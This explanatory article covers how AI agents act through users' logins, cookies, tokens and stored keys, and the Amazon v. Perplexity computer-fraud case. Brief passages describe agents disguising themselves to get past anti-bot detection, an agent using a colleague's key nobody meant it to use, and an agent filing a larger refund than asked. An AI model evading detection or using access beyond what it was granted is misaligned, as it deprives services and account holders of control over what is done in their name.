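# AI agents acting through human and enterprise credentials

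## How does an AI agent come to act through someone else's login?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on a computer, such as clicking buttons, sending messages or making payments. Online shops, banks and company systems generally accept such actions only from inside an account, and nearly all accounts belong to people or organisations. An agent working there therefore uses a login, key or token that the service issued to someone else. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer agents that do this. Using someone else's credentials raises legal, security and record-keeping questions, and many of the answers depend on how the agent gets access to the account.

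An office worker wants a supplier to refund $40 for a damaged delivery. On Monday she describes the damage to an AI assistant, which drafts a refund request. She reads the draft, corrects the order number, pastes the text into the form on the supplier's website and submits it. On Tuesday another box arrives damaged. She is logged in to the supplier's site under her company's account, using a browser that contains an agent, and she types "sort out the refund for this one". The agent finds the order, fills in the form and submits it. The supplier receives nearly the same request on both days, and its records show the same account making it.

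Monday's version is advisory use, in which the AI only produces text or advice and a person carries out every act. On Tuesday the agent acts. The company is the account holder, the supplier's website is the service, and the firm that makes the agent is the agent vendor. A credential is anything a system accepts as proof of who is acting, and the worker's browser presented one on both days. Authentication establishes who is acting. Here, the site matched the request to the company's account. Authorization determines what that party may do, and the site's rules let this account claim refunds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, describes authorization as deciding whether this agent may perform this action, for this entity, at this time.

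Both checks can succeed without anyone having agreed that an agent may file claims. A formal approval is a decision that a particular actor may do a particular act, made by someone with the authority to decide, such as an employer, regulator, court or service. The worker's manager may have approved her to claim refunds, and the supplier may have approved the company as a customer, without anyone on either side having considered an agent.

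South observes that pressing a button is a clear, auditable sign of what the user wants, whereas an agent has to infer this from loose text, documents or images. On Monday the worker specified the order number and the amount herself, but on Tuesday the agent inferred both from a seven-word sentence that the supplier never received.

### What a credential proves

A password proves that whoever typed it knows the account's secret. It works until the account holder or the service (at work, often an administrator) changes it. Many services also use a second factor, such as a code on a phone, as evidence that the person logging in has the phone.

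After a user logs in, the service replaces the password with a cookie so that the user doesn't have to type the password for every page. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), a court filing by a digital-rights group and four other organisations, describes the mechanism. The service generates the cookie, a unique string of characters, and sends it to the browser, which stores it and returns it on later visits so that the service can recognise the user without a new login. This session cookie proves only that the browser has a copy of a string the service issued after a successful login. The service chooses how long the cookie lasts, from minutes at a cautious bank to months at a shop. Logging out normally cancels it, and the service can also cancel it directly. Until it expires or is cancelled, the cookie is enough to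 enter the account without the password or second factor, according to the technology news site Notebookcheck.

Programs usually connect to a service through its application programming interface (API), which takes requests from software. An API key is a long string that the service issues to an account holder for use in a program. It proves that the program has a copy of the key, and the service attributes every call to the key's owner. Many API keys have no expiry date and work until the owner or an administrator deletes them.

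An access token is a credential that lets software do only what a list of permissions, called its scope, allows, without holding the password. The token proves that the service, or a login system the service trusts, granted those permissions to some piece of software. It typically lasts for minutes or hours, although a companion "refresh token" often lets the software get new ones for much longer. The account holder can usually end this access by disconnecting the software in the account's settings, and the service or an employer's administrator can end it too.

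A service account is an account that a company creates for a program. It has its own keys or tokens as credentials, and lasts until an administrator disables it. A request from a service account proves that the caller has those credentials, but does not show which employee started the program. Service accounts are one kind of non-human identity, a term that covers any account, key or certificate that an organisation issues to software. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe one of the stricter forms, a short-lived certificate that a running program receives only after an issuing system has verified the program's properties. They note that even this certificate proves only that a trusted process is making the call, and does not guarantee what the process will do next.

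In each case, the service checks that the caller has the password, cookie, key or token, and infers from this who the caller is. It can't directly observe the person or program making the request. Anthropic's Claude desktop app, for example, contains a separate browser for the agent. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, that browser offers on first use to import cookies from the user's Chrome, Edge, Brave or Firefox (on Windows, only from Firefox). The user picks the sites from a list, with banks, email and sign-in providers at the top, and then stays signed in to them in Claude's browser. The copied cookies are generally enough for the sites to accept the second browser, without the user typing a password or the sites issuing new credentials.

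Some services add further checks, such as tying a token to one device or requiring a new login when a known cookie arrives from an unfamiliar IP address. These checks make a stolen credential harder to use elsewhere, but they do much less to stop an agent that the account holder has installed on the right device.

Agents get access to credentials in four main ways: through the user's own browser, a browser on the vendor's servers, a connector the user authorizes, and keys already on the user's machine.

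### An agent in the user's own browser

The exchange on the worker's Tuesday goes roughly like this. She types her instruction. The agent software in the browser captures the current page as a picture, text or both, and sends it with the instruction to the vendor's servers. The model there chooses the next step, such as clicking the returns link, and sends it back. The browser performs the click and sends the supplier's site the same kind of request a manual click would, with the cookie attached. The site responds with a new page, the software captures it, and the cycle repeats until the form is submitted.

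The best-documented example is Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, because Amazon sued over it. EFF and its co-signatories, who wrote in support of Perplexity, divide Comet into three parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an "Assistant" feature inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. Only the browser communicates with the website. It also handles the login, and the password stays on the user's device. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court found this account consistent with both parties' descriptions, and ruled in August 2026 that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court's own summary, which appears in *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), also describes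 this arrangement, with screenshots going out and navigation instructions coming back.

Anthropic's equivalent is an extension for Google's Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, it can read, click, type and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the permissions that a user must grant at installation. A "scripting" permission lets Claude read the text of a page. A "debugger" permission gives it access to a tool that programmers normally use to test websites, which lets it press buttons, type and take screenshots.

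The model doesn't need access to the cookie. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post on the case, explains that the agent only has to tell the browser where to go, and the browser attaches the stored secrets automatically, as it does when a person browses. An agent that shares none of the user's cookies and passwords is just another visitor to the site, but one that shares all of them is, in the post's phrase, "basically the user". Passwords can also be kept from the model. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes an arrangement in which the password manager 1Password fills in the login directly, so that passwords and one-time codes never enter the material that Claude processes.

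Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and Anthropic says anything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. So even if the supplier's cookie never leaves the worker's laptop, her company's order history, prices and delivery addresses can be sent to Anthropic's servers. Statements that credentials "stay on your device" are accurate, but they don't cover the data those credentials give access to.

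Microsoft's version for offices, Copilot Cowork, opens a hidden tab in the user's own Edge browser. It uses the browser's existing cookies, sessions and single sign-on (one work login that opens many systems). Microsoft says the agent has the same access as the user, "no more and no less", so the organisation's web filters and data-protection rules also apply to it. When a site asks for proof that a human is present or for a code from a phone, Cowork stops and brings the tab to the front so the user can respond, then continues in the renewed session. An administrator has to switch the feature on before anyone in the organisation can use it.

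Google offers a similar function in Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the browser's password manager can, with the user's permission, sign in to sites for the agent without showing it the password. Google also marks the sites the agent visited with an icon in the user's Chrome history, which those sites cannot access.

One in-between design is the ChatGPT desktop app, which contains a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its data separate from the Chrome profile. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT may suggest using a Chrome extension instead when a task needs a login that exists only in Chrome. (In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI directs users of Atlas, its earlier stand-alone browser, to this app and the extension.) The difference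 is small for the website, because requests still arrive from the user's computer with a valid cookie.

The location of the browser is weak evidence of who is directing it, even when it runs on the user's own computer. Educated Guesswork notes that nothing in the design stops a vendor from bypassing the model and sending its own instructions to the browser, which would carry them out with the user's logins whether or not the user had asked for anything. The post does not accuse Perplexity of doing this, but it is technically possible with every product in this group.

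### A browser on the vendor's servers

ChatGPT Work, a mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT for longer tasks on its paid plans, can use a cloud browser, which runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's systems and continues after the user closes their laptop. The browser starts with none of the user's logins. When it reaches a sign-in page, it pauses and shows the user a secure form. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the form sends the username and password directly to the remote browser, that the model cannot see them there, and that ChatGPT does not store them.

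The login persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the browser's data, and until then the session cookie stays on a computer that the vendor runs. If the worker had used this route on Tuesday, closing her laptop would not have interrupted the refund or ended the session. To end it before it expired, she would have had to clear the data in ChatGPT's settings or, if the supplier offers such a control, cancel the session from the supplier's side. OpenAI intends ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before a payment, a booking or another step that is hard to reverse.

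The requests that reach the supplier would also be different, because they now come from OpenAI's network and OpenAI signs them. OpenAI describes the signing in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, instructions for website operators that date from before the cloud browser could log in. Each request carries a cryptographic signature under a public standard, HTTP Message Signatures, and a header that gives chatgpt.com as the source. The website can fetch OpenAI's public key and confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. The signature identifies the vendor's system but not the user, whom the site still recognises by the cookie, and it contains no evidence that the user wanted this particular act.

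A single task can move from the user's own browser to a remote one. Google's agent Gemini Spark can work in either the user's Chrome, where it can use every site the user is signed in to, or a remote browser. Google warns that if the user turns the device off partway through a task, Spark may continue in the remote browser, where it has to stop at any sign-in page until the user takes over. A website might then receive requests for the same task first from a home internet connection and later from a data centre, with a new login in between.

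### A connector that the user authorizes

Many services let outside software in through a more formal procedure called OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder authorize one piece of software to act on another service with an access token. If the supplier supported OAuth, the worker would choose "connect" in her AI product, which would send her to the supplier's own website. She would log in there, without the vendor seeing her login details, and read a screen listing the software and the permissions it wanted, such as viewing orders and filing refund claims. If she agreed, the supplier would send her browser back with a one-time code, which the vendor's server would exchange for an access token. From then on, the server would call the supplier's API directly, without needing a browser or screenshots.

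ChatGPT has connected apps and plugins, Claude has connectors, and Gemini has Connected Apps. South calls this OAuth consent procedure the primary mechanism for granting authority to agents that reach consumer services such as email. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin over the cloud browser whenever one supports the task directly, although ChatGPT may combine the two. For example, it may read a tracking number in a connected mailbox and then look up the parcel on the carrier's website.

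A token's scope limits what the agent can do, so an agent whose token only permits reading orders cannot file a refund claim. A browser session has no comparable limit, and South warns that agents operating the visual interface bypass the controls that services have built into their APIs. A token also lets the service log the names of both the software and the user, because the service issued it to registered software on behalf of a particular user.

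The names in a service's logs can be less informative than they look. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Under MCP, the agent calls an intermediate server, which then calls the final service, such as Salesforce or GitHub. South reports that MCP had not fully standardized how the intermediate server proves its identity to the final service, and that developers often relied on custom arrangements. The final service may therefore log the user, the connector or a general account owned by the connector's operator. To support its growth, MCP has also let any software register itself as a client, which South criticises for producing large numbers of anonymous clients. A log entry that names one of these clients does little to identify it.

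### Keys already on the user's machine

A programmer's computer stores API keys in configuration files, and its command-line tools for code repositories and cloud providers save logins so that the programmer doesn't have to enter them again. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex runs commands on that computer, normally under the programmer's own user account. If the agent runs the command that uploads code to GitHub, the upload tool finds the stored key and uses it, as it would for the programmer. No consent screen appears, because the programmer set up the key months before the agent was installed, and GitHub treats the upload like any other made with that key.

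How much an agent can reach this way depends on its settings. Most coding agents can ask before they run a command, and some can work in a sandbox, a part of the machine closed off from the rest. Without such a barrier, the agent can open anything the user can. If it reads a text file that contains a key, the key goes to the vendor's model with the rest of the file. Browser agents mostly avoid this risk because the browser handles cookies internally.

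Desktop agents can gain access through open programs as well as keys. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app lets users choose which applications ChatGPT may operate and review the list later. If an email program or accounting package is already open, the agent can use the existing session without logging in.

Companies often deliberately run agents on their own servers under credentials that weren't issued to the agents. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or on credentials that originally belonged to people. Shared keys make the logs harder to interpret, because if four scripts and an agent all use one key, the service records them as the same caller.

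The table sets out the usual case for each route. Individual products and services vary, particularly in what they log.

| Route | Where the credential sits | Which computer contacts the service | What the service sees | What its logs record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the user's own browser | In the browser on the user's device | The user's | Ordinary browser traffic with the user's cookie, from the user's network | The user's account |
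| Browser on the vendor's servers | In a remote browser that the vendor runs | The vendor's | Browser traffic with the user's cookie, from the vendor's network, sometimes with a signature | The user's account and the vendor's address; the signature if the service checks it |
| Connector through OAuth | On the server of the vendor or connector operator | That server | API calls with a token for one user and one piece of software | Usually the user's account and the software's name |
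| Coding or desktop agent | In files, saved logins and open programs on the user's machine | Usually the user's | Calls from the user's normal tools with the user's key, or with a service account's | The owner of the key or account |

Identity specialists call it impersonation when an agent acts with a person's own credential, so that records show only the person, and delegation when the credential names both the person and the agent. South wants delegation to replace impersonation, because gaps in accountability arise when services cannot tell agents from their users. Whether this can happen depends largely on what the token contains.

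### What else a service can observe

Along with a credential, a service receives the network address a request came from and its headers, which are short labels that describe the browser and the request. Scripts on the page can also measure typing and pointer movements. The service may be able to guess from this information that software is using the account, even when the login is valid.

The most obvious label is the user-agent string, in which a browser states its name and version. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity accused Comet of presenting itself as Google Chrome. Educated Guesswork accepts that Comet sends Chrome's string but disputes that this is sinister. Vivaldi and Brave often do the same, because websites often switch off features for browsers they do not recognise, and Chrome's own string contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari" for similar historical reasons. Whatever Perplexity's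 motive, any software can copy the string, so it is of little use to a service unless the software identifies itself honestly.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Vendors of seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could use to check a visitor, and only one agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The maker of Browser Use, another agent in the survey, advertised that it could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

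This kind of imitation leaves traces. Browsers attach labels to their requests, called Sec-Fetch headers, which show among other things whether a request opens a new page and whether a user's action triggered it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined the headers of six agents and found that Browser Use broke the rules for these labels in 89% of its requests, for example by opening a page without the label that marks a user's action. All six agents, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also varied the order of their headers far more than expected. The paper suggests that the agents adapt the order to the task as part of their reasoning, though the automation software underneath them seems at least as likely a cause. Either way, vendors can fix these faults once they know about them, so a detection method that relies on them may not last.

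An odd header suggests that software filled in the refund form, but the supplier in the example would also care whether the worker asked for the refund, whether she asked for $40 or $400, and whether her employer lets her use an agent for claims. The header doesn't show any of this. A service that recognises an agent can still turn it away, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse assistant in September 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

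## Does computer-fraud law forbid an agent that the account holder has let in?

Computer-fraud law probably does not forbid such an agent if it works inside the user's own browser and the dispute arises in the western United States. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity, because the customer who uses Perplexity's Comet browser enters Amazon's computers and Perplexity itself does not. The judges did not decide whether a service can withdraw permission from an agent that the account holder wants to use. That question may well decide a case about an agent that runs on the vendor's own servers.

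### What the service has to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorized computer access. The first version, from 1984, covered government computers and those holding financial or national-security data. Congress extended it in 1996 to any "protected computer", a term that now includes every computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, and so practically every web server. The Act is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion in the Comet case, listed what a company must prove when it sues under section 1030(a)(2), the provision Amazon used:

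1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorization, or beyond the access it was authorized to have,
3. and thereby obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. with losses to one or more people of at least $5,000 in total within one year.

An agent that reads an order history has obtained information, so disputes about agents focus on access, authorization and sometimes loss. Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent on tools to detect and block Comet, and the trial judge accepted that those hours cost well over $5,000. It isn't certain that such costs qualify as loss, because the Supreme Court described the Act's definition of loss in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files. A prosecutor can bring the basic criminal charge without proving any loss.

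California's own statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) of 1987, applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes access to one. It defines access broadly and doesn't require a minimum loss of $5,000, so companies that sue in California usually plead both the state and federal laws.

### Whose permission counts

The CFAA does not define "authorization". Before Comet, courts rarely had to decide who had accessed a computer. The parties nearly always disputed whether that person had permission, as Wu (2026) observes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in a Harvard law journal's online digest.

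*United States v. Nosal* (2016), usually called Nosal II because the case had reached the Ninth Circuit once before, was about a shared password. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive-search firm, to start a competitor. The firm ended system access for him and two colleagues who joined him. The colleagues then copied data from the firm's candidate database using the login of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and gave it willingly. The court upheld Nosal's conviction by two votes to one, reasoning that the firm controlled the database and an employee could not restore permission the firm had withdrawn. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he saw no workable line between this and the password sharing that millions of people do every day.

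*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to an agent vendor's situation. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's internet address, but Power continued by switching to other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably rely on its users' permission until the letter arrived, but afterwards needed Facebook's permission as well. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe-deposit box and enters the bank carrying a shotgun; the bank can ban that person even if the friend has given permission. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

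The Supreme Court then narrowed the Act in *Van Buren*. A police sergeant had broken department policy by looking up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, despite his improper purpose, because he had a valid login and was entitled to run such searches. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system or a particular area within it. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too.

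In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. Public pages have no gate, so LinkedIn's objection probably could not make the collection unauthorized. (hiQ later lost to LinkedIn on a contract claim, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes.)

An agent that compares prices on public product pages is therefore fairly safe under the CFAA, whoever runs it. When an agent works inside a customer's account, Power Ventures and Van Buren support different conclusions. Amazon's objection to Comet resembles Facebook's letter because Amazon is telling an outside company to stay away, but it also resembles the police department's policy because it restricts how people with valid logins may use them.

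### Amazon sues Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. It repeated this after the launch, and on 31 October 2025 it sent a cease-and-desist letter. There, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading its efforts to identify the agent. It objected that Perplexity, in its terms, claimed broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

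Perplexity responded publicly on 4 November. It called the letter a threat to all internet users and, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported, stated that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device. Amazon sued the same day, according to Semafor, and asked for an immediate order against the agent. In the complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon wrote that it required agents to identify themselves so that it could protect its customers, and that criminals could hijack Comet to steal customers' data. It did not object to agents as such. Perplexity replied, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Both claims could be true, because an agent can ignore sponsored products and an attacker can trick it.

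Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco thought the case close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that normally lasts until trial, on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and she followed Power Ventures in holding that the customer's permission was not enough. Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from accessing protected areas of Amazon.com or providing access to them. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit suspended the order before it was due to start on 17 March. The court later extended the suspension until the end of the appeal.

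At the June hearing, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers itself. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. On 4 August the three-judge panel lifted the injunction and sent the case back to the trial court.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit continues, and in its amended complaint Amazon disputes what Perplexity told the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

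### Why the panel held that the user accessed Amazon

The panel needed to decide only the first item on the CFAA list, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. If Perplexity had not, it didn't matter whether it had permission.

The judges began by adopting EFF's description of Comet and accepting as settled that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

Perplexity might still have used a tool to gain access. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and Smith read that word to mean a person, which in law includes a company. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot itself access a computer. (He took his definition from the federal chapter on firearms, but the CFAA's own definition of "person" also covers companies.) This reading rules out the software as the defendant but does not establish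 whether it is the customer's tool or Perplexity's, since both qualify as persons.

The panel relied on Van Buren to choose between them. In that case, the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of it. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions to the Assistant, and the panel held that these activities "by themselves" were not entry; the customer entered, with the Assistant's help.

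The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA's words mean the same in civil and criminal cases, so Perplexity benefited from the rule even though it faced no criminal charge. The judges said that if Perplexity were violating the statute, its customers could be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding the offence merely for asking Comet to shop. They doubted that Congress had intended this.

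Power Ventures was the obvious obstacle. Smith wrote that the cases differ "in several respects" but explained only one: the court in 2016 had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had devoted its analysis to authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Power's own systems caused messages to go onto Facebook without passing through a user's machine. That distinction is sensible, but Smith did not draw it.

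Perplexity had relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a trial court refused to hold a company liable for a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. The panel did not think that case matched either, because BrandTotal's extension passively recorded what users received in their normal browsing, and the Assistant appears to do more. The panel still ruled for Perplexity, which gave browser software more protection than the *BrandTotal* decision had.

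Amazon's California claim failed for the same reason as its federal one, but this is the least developed part of the opinion. The panel accepted that the CDAFA may define access more broadly, but reasoned that the law still focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. Perplexity's servers choose a link and send back the instruction to click it, and the panel did not explain why that could not count as causing access, even if the user also causes it.

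The judges found little evidence that Amazon needed urgent protection. Amazon's declarations warned that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, but customers choose to use Comet and might not blame Amazon for the results. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the alleged security risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon.

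The panel predicted, from an early record, who would win at trial. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorization, whether Amazon's costs met the $5,000 requirement or whether a vendor could be liable in tort (for a civil wrong such as trespass). The judges also left open whether a vendor with more control over its agent might itself access a service's computers. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the theories the court did not address include trespass to chattels (wrongful interference with someone's property, in this case a server), interference with a contract and the federal ban on circumventing copyright protection.

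### How much steering makes a vendor responsible?

Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) records that Amazon had called Comet "a textbook violation". Amazon argued that Perplexity does much more than supply a browser. Apple's Safari can fill in an address at the checkout, but it doesn't select the products. Comet's Assistant navigates the shop on instructions from Perplexity's servers, and in Amazon's view that makes Perplexity responsible for their results.

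This argument has force, because the lack of direct contact cannot be a complete defence. If someone took over a stranger's laptop and used it to break into a bank's systems, his own machine would never connect to the bank, but a court would surely still hold that he had accessed the bank's computers. Perplexity differs from this intruder because its customer installed the software, has a valid account and asked for the purchase. The data path is evidence of who is in charge, but the panel's result is persuasive largely because the customer made the request.

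If a vendor misused the browser as Educated Guesswork warned, by sending it instructions the user had never asked for, the data path would still be the same, with the user's computer contacting the shop. But it would be odd to hold that the user had intentionally gone there. The panel's reservation about control allows for a different result in such a case.

Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed another brief, ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight Institute describes as urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of both statutes. The panel had a similar worry about breadth, citing the Ninth Circuit's first Nosal decision, from 2012, in which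 the court warned against turning harmless everyday behaviour into a federal crime just because it involves a computer. That warning is a good reason to interpret "access" narrowly, but it is less useful for deciding which of two parties gained access.

In comments appended to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). Goldman calls the facts of *RMG* murky, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software that bought scarce tickets faster than ordinary customers could. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

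Under the panel's reasoning, Ticketmaster arguably should have pursued only the brokers. Alternatively, Goldman suggests, Amazon may deserve to win against Perplexity on other grounds. He expects courts to examine closely what each vendor does for its users, and to hold a vendor responsible once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. This could reconcile the cases, but it would lead to inconsistent results and expensive lawsuits. RMG's relaying would probably matter under the panel's approach, because it put RMG's own equipment between the brokers and Ticketmaster. Comet has no such relay, but some other agents do.

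### Applying the ruling to the four routes

The panel's reasoning fits most agents that run in the user's own browser. The deciding point in the Comet appeal was that the user's machine contacts the service, which is also true of Claude in Chrome, Google's auto browse and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. A court would still have to look at how much control each vendor exercises.

When the browser runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor's machine holds the session cookie and sends the requests. Cooley expects agents that do not use the user's computer as a relay to carry more legal risk. A court could still find that the user is the one accessing the service, by controlling the vendor's machine remotely. Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they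 pressed the button. But that was a copyright ruling, and a customer who records one programme leaves far fewer decisions to the machine than a user who asks ChatGPT to find and book a hotel.

If the vendor does count as having accessed the service, Power Ventures becomes the main precedent, and the user's permission may be enough only until the service tells the vendor to stop. A vendor that kept sending its cloud browser to a shop after receiving a cease-and-desist letter would be in much the same position as Power. An agent such as Google's Gemini Spark can move from the user's browser to a remote one, so who is accessing the shop might change during a single purchase.

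When a user connects an agent through OAuth, the vendor's or connector operator's server normally calls the service directly. The company can therefore make little use of the panel's argument about access, but it has a much better argument about authorization, because the service itself issued the token. In Van Buren's terms, the token's scope works like a set of gates, and cancelling the token closes them all. An agent would exceed its authorized access if it exploited a technical flaw to file refund claims with a token for reading orders.

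A coding agent that uses a programmer's stored key also resembles Comet, since the request usually comes from the programmer's own machine. When a company runs an agent on its own servers under a service account, the company most likely counts as the person who accesses the other system. If it is also the account holder, it normally has permission. The harder case is when an agent finds a credential that nobody meant it to use, such as a colleague's key in a shared folder. The programmer's own permission does not cover that key, but it may be hard to prove that the programmer intended the access.

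### Whose errand is the agent running?

Wu argues that the location of the software is a poor basis for liability, because agents increasingly run on vendors' servers and users may not know where their agent is running. A proposal that Orin Kerr, a scholar of computer-crime law, first made in 2016 for people who share passwords avoids this problem. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applied it to Amazon's suit while the appeal was pending.

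Kerr uses "agent" in its older legal sense, for someone who acts on another person's behalf. He argues that if an account holder gives someone her login, that person shares her authorization when, and only when, acting as her agent. He draws on a trespass case in which a business owner gave an employee his house key so that the employee could feed his pets. On this approach, the employee would be authorized to enter the home to feed the pets, but not for the employee's own purposes.

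Wu extends the test to companies that run AI agents. An AI system cannot hold legal authority, so the test is whether the vendor behind it was serving the user. Courts should presume that it was. The service could rebut this by identifying a particular access that served the vendor's own ends, such as using a shopper's session to build the vendor's own price database. The trial judge found that Perplexity took data from accounts only to carry out customers' requests, so the presumption would still protect it.

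On Wu's view, it would not matter to the result that Comet looked like Chrome in Amazon's records. He argues that Amazon's block targeted the customer's choice of software, while the customer's login stayed valid. He cites *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), in which a support company used automated tools to download materials for Oracle's customers, although Oracle's terms banned the method. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the CDAFA, because the customers were entitled to the materials. *Van Buren* does not fully support Wu's argument, because the Supreme Court expressly left open which kinds of restriction count as gates.

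Kerr's test explains the difference between Perplexity and a hacker better than the data path does, and it would give the same result for a cloud browser and a local one. But it is hard to reconcile with Power Ventures, where Power also had its users' permission and the court still let Facebook revoke Power's access. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel generally cannot overrule an earlier one, which may be one reason this panel decided the case on access and avoided the question of authorization.

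The test is also hard to prove either way, because only the user and the vendor know what the user asked for. The service would often have to sue to find out. Wu replies that the service can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. The test is harder to apply to honest mistakes. If the office worker asks for a $40 refund and the agent claims $400, the vendor has gained nothing, but the agent has not done what she asked. Agency law covers acts that are necessary or incidental to the task, and courts would have to decide how far that includes acts based on a model's misunderstanding.

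### Where this leaves users

The ruling removes one legal risk for users, because they cannot be Perplexity's accomplices if Perplexity isn't breaking in. But it also makes the customer the person who accesses Amazon, so a service that still wants to use the CFAA might bring a claim against the customer. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes working out who did the accessing as the challenging part, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring such claims against users.

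The risk to an ordinary shopper looks small. A customer with a working password normally has authorization, breaching the terms does not by itself create liability, and one person's shopping would rarely cause $5,000 of loss. The risk would grow if Amazon closed the account and told the customer to stay away, and the customer then sent an agent in through a relative's login. Amazon's terms allow it to close accounts for using Comet, but according to Wu, nothing in the record suggests that it has.

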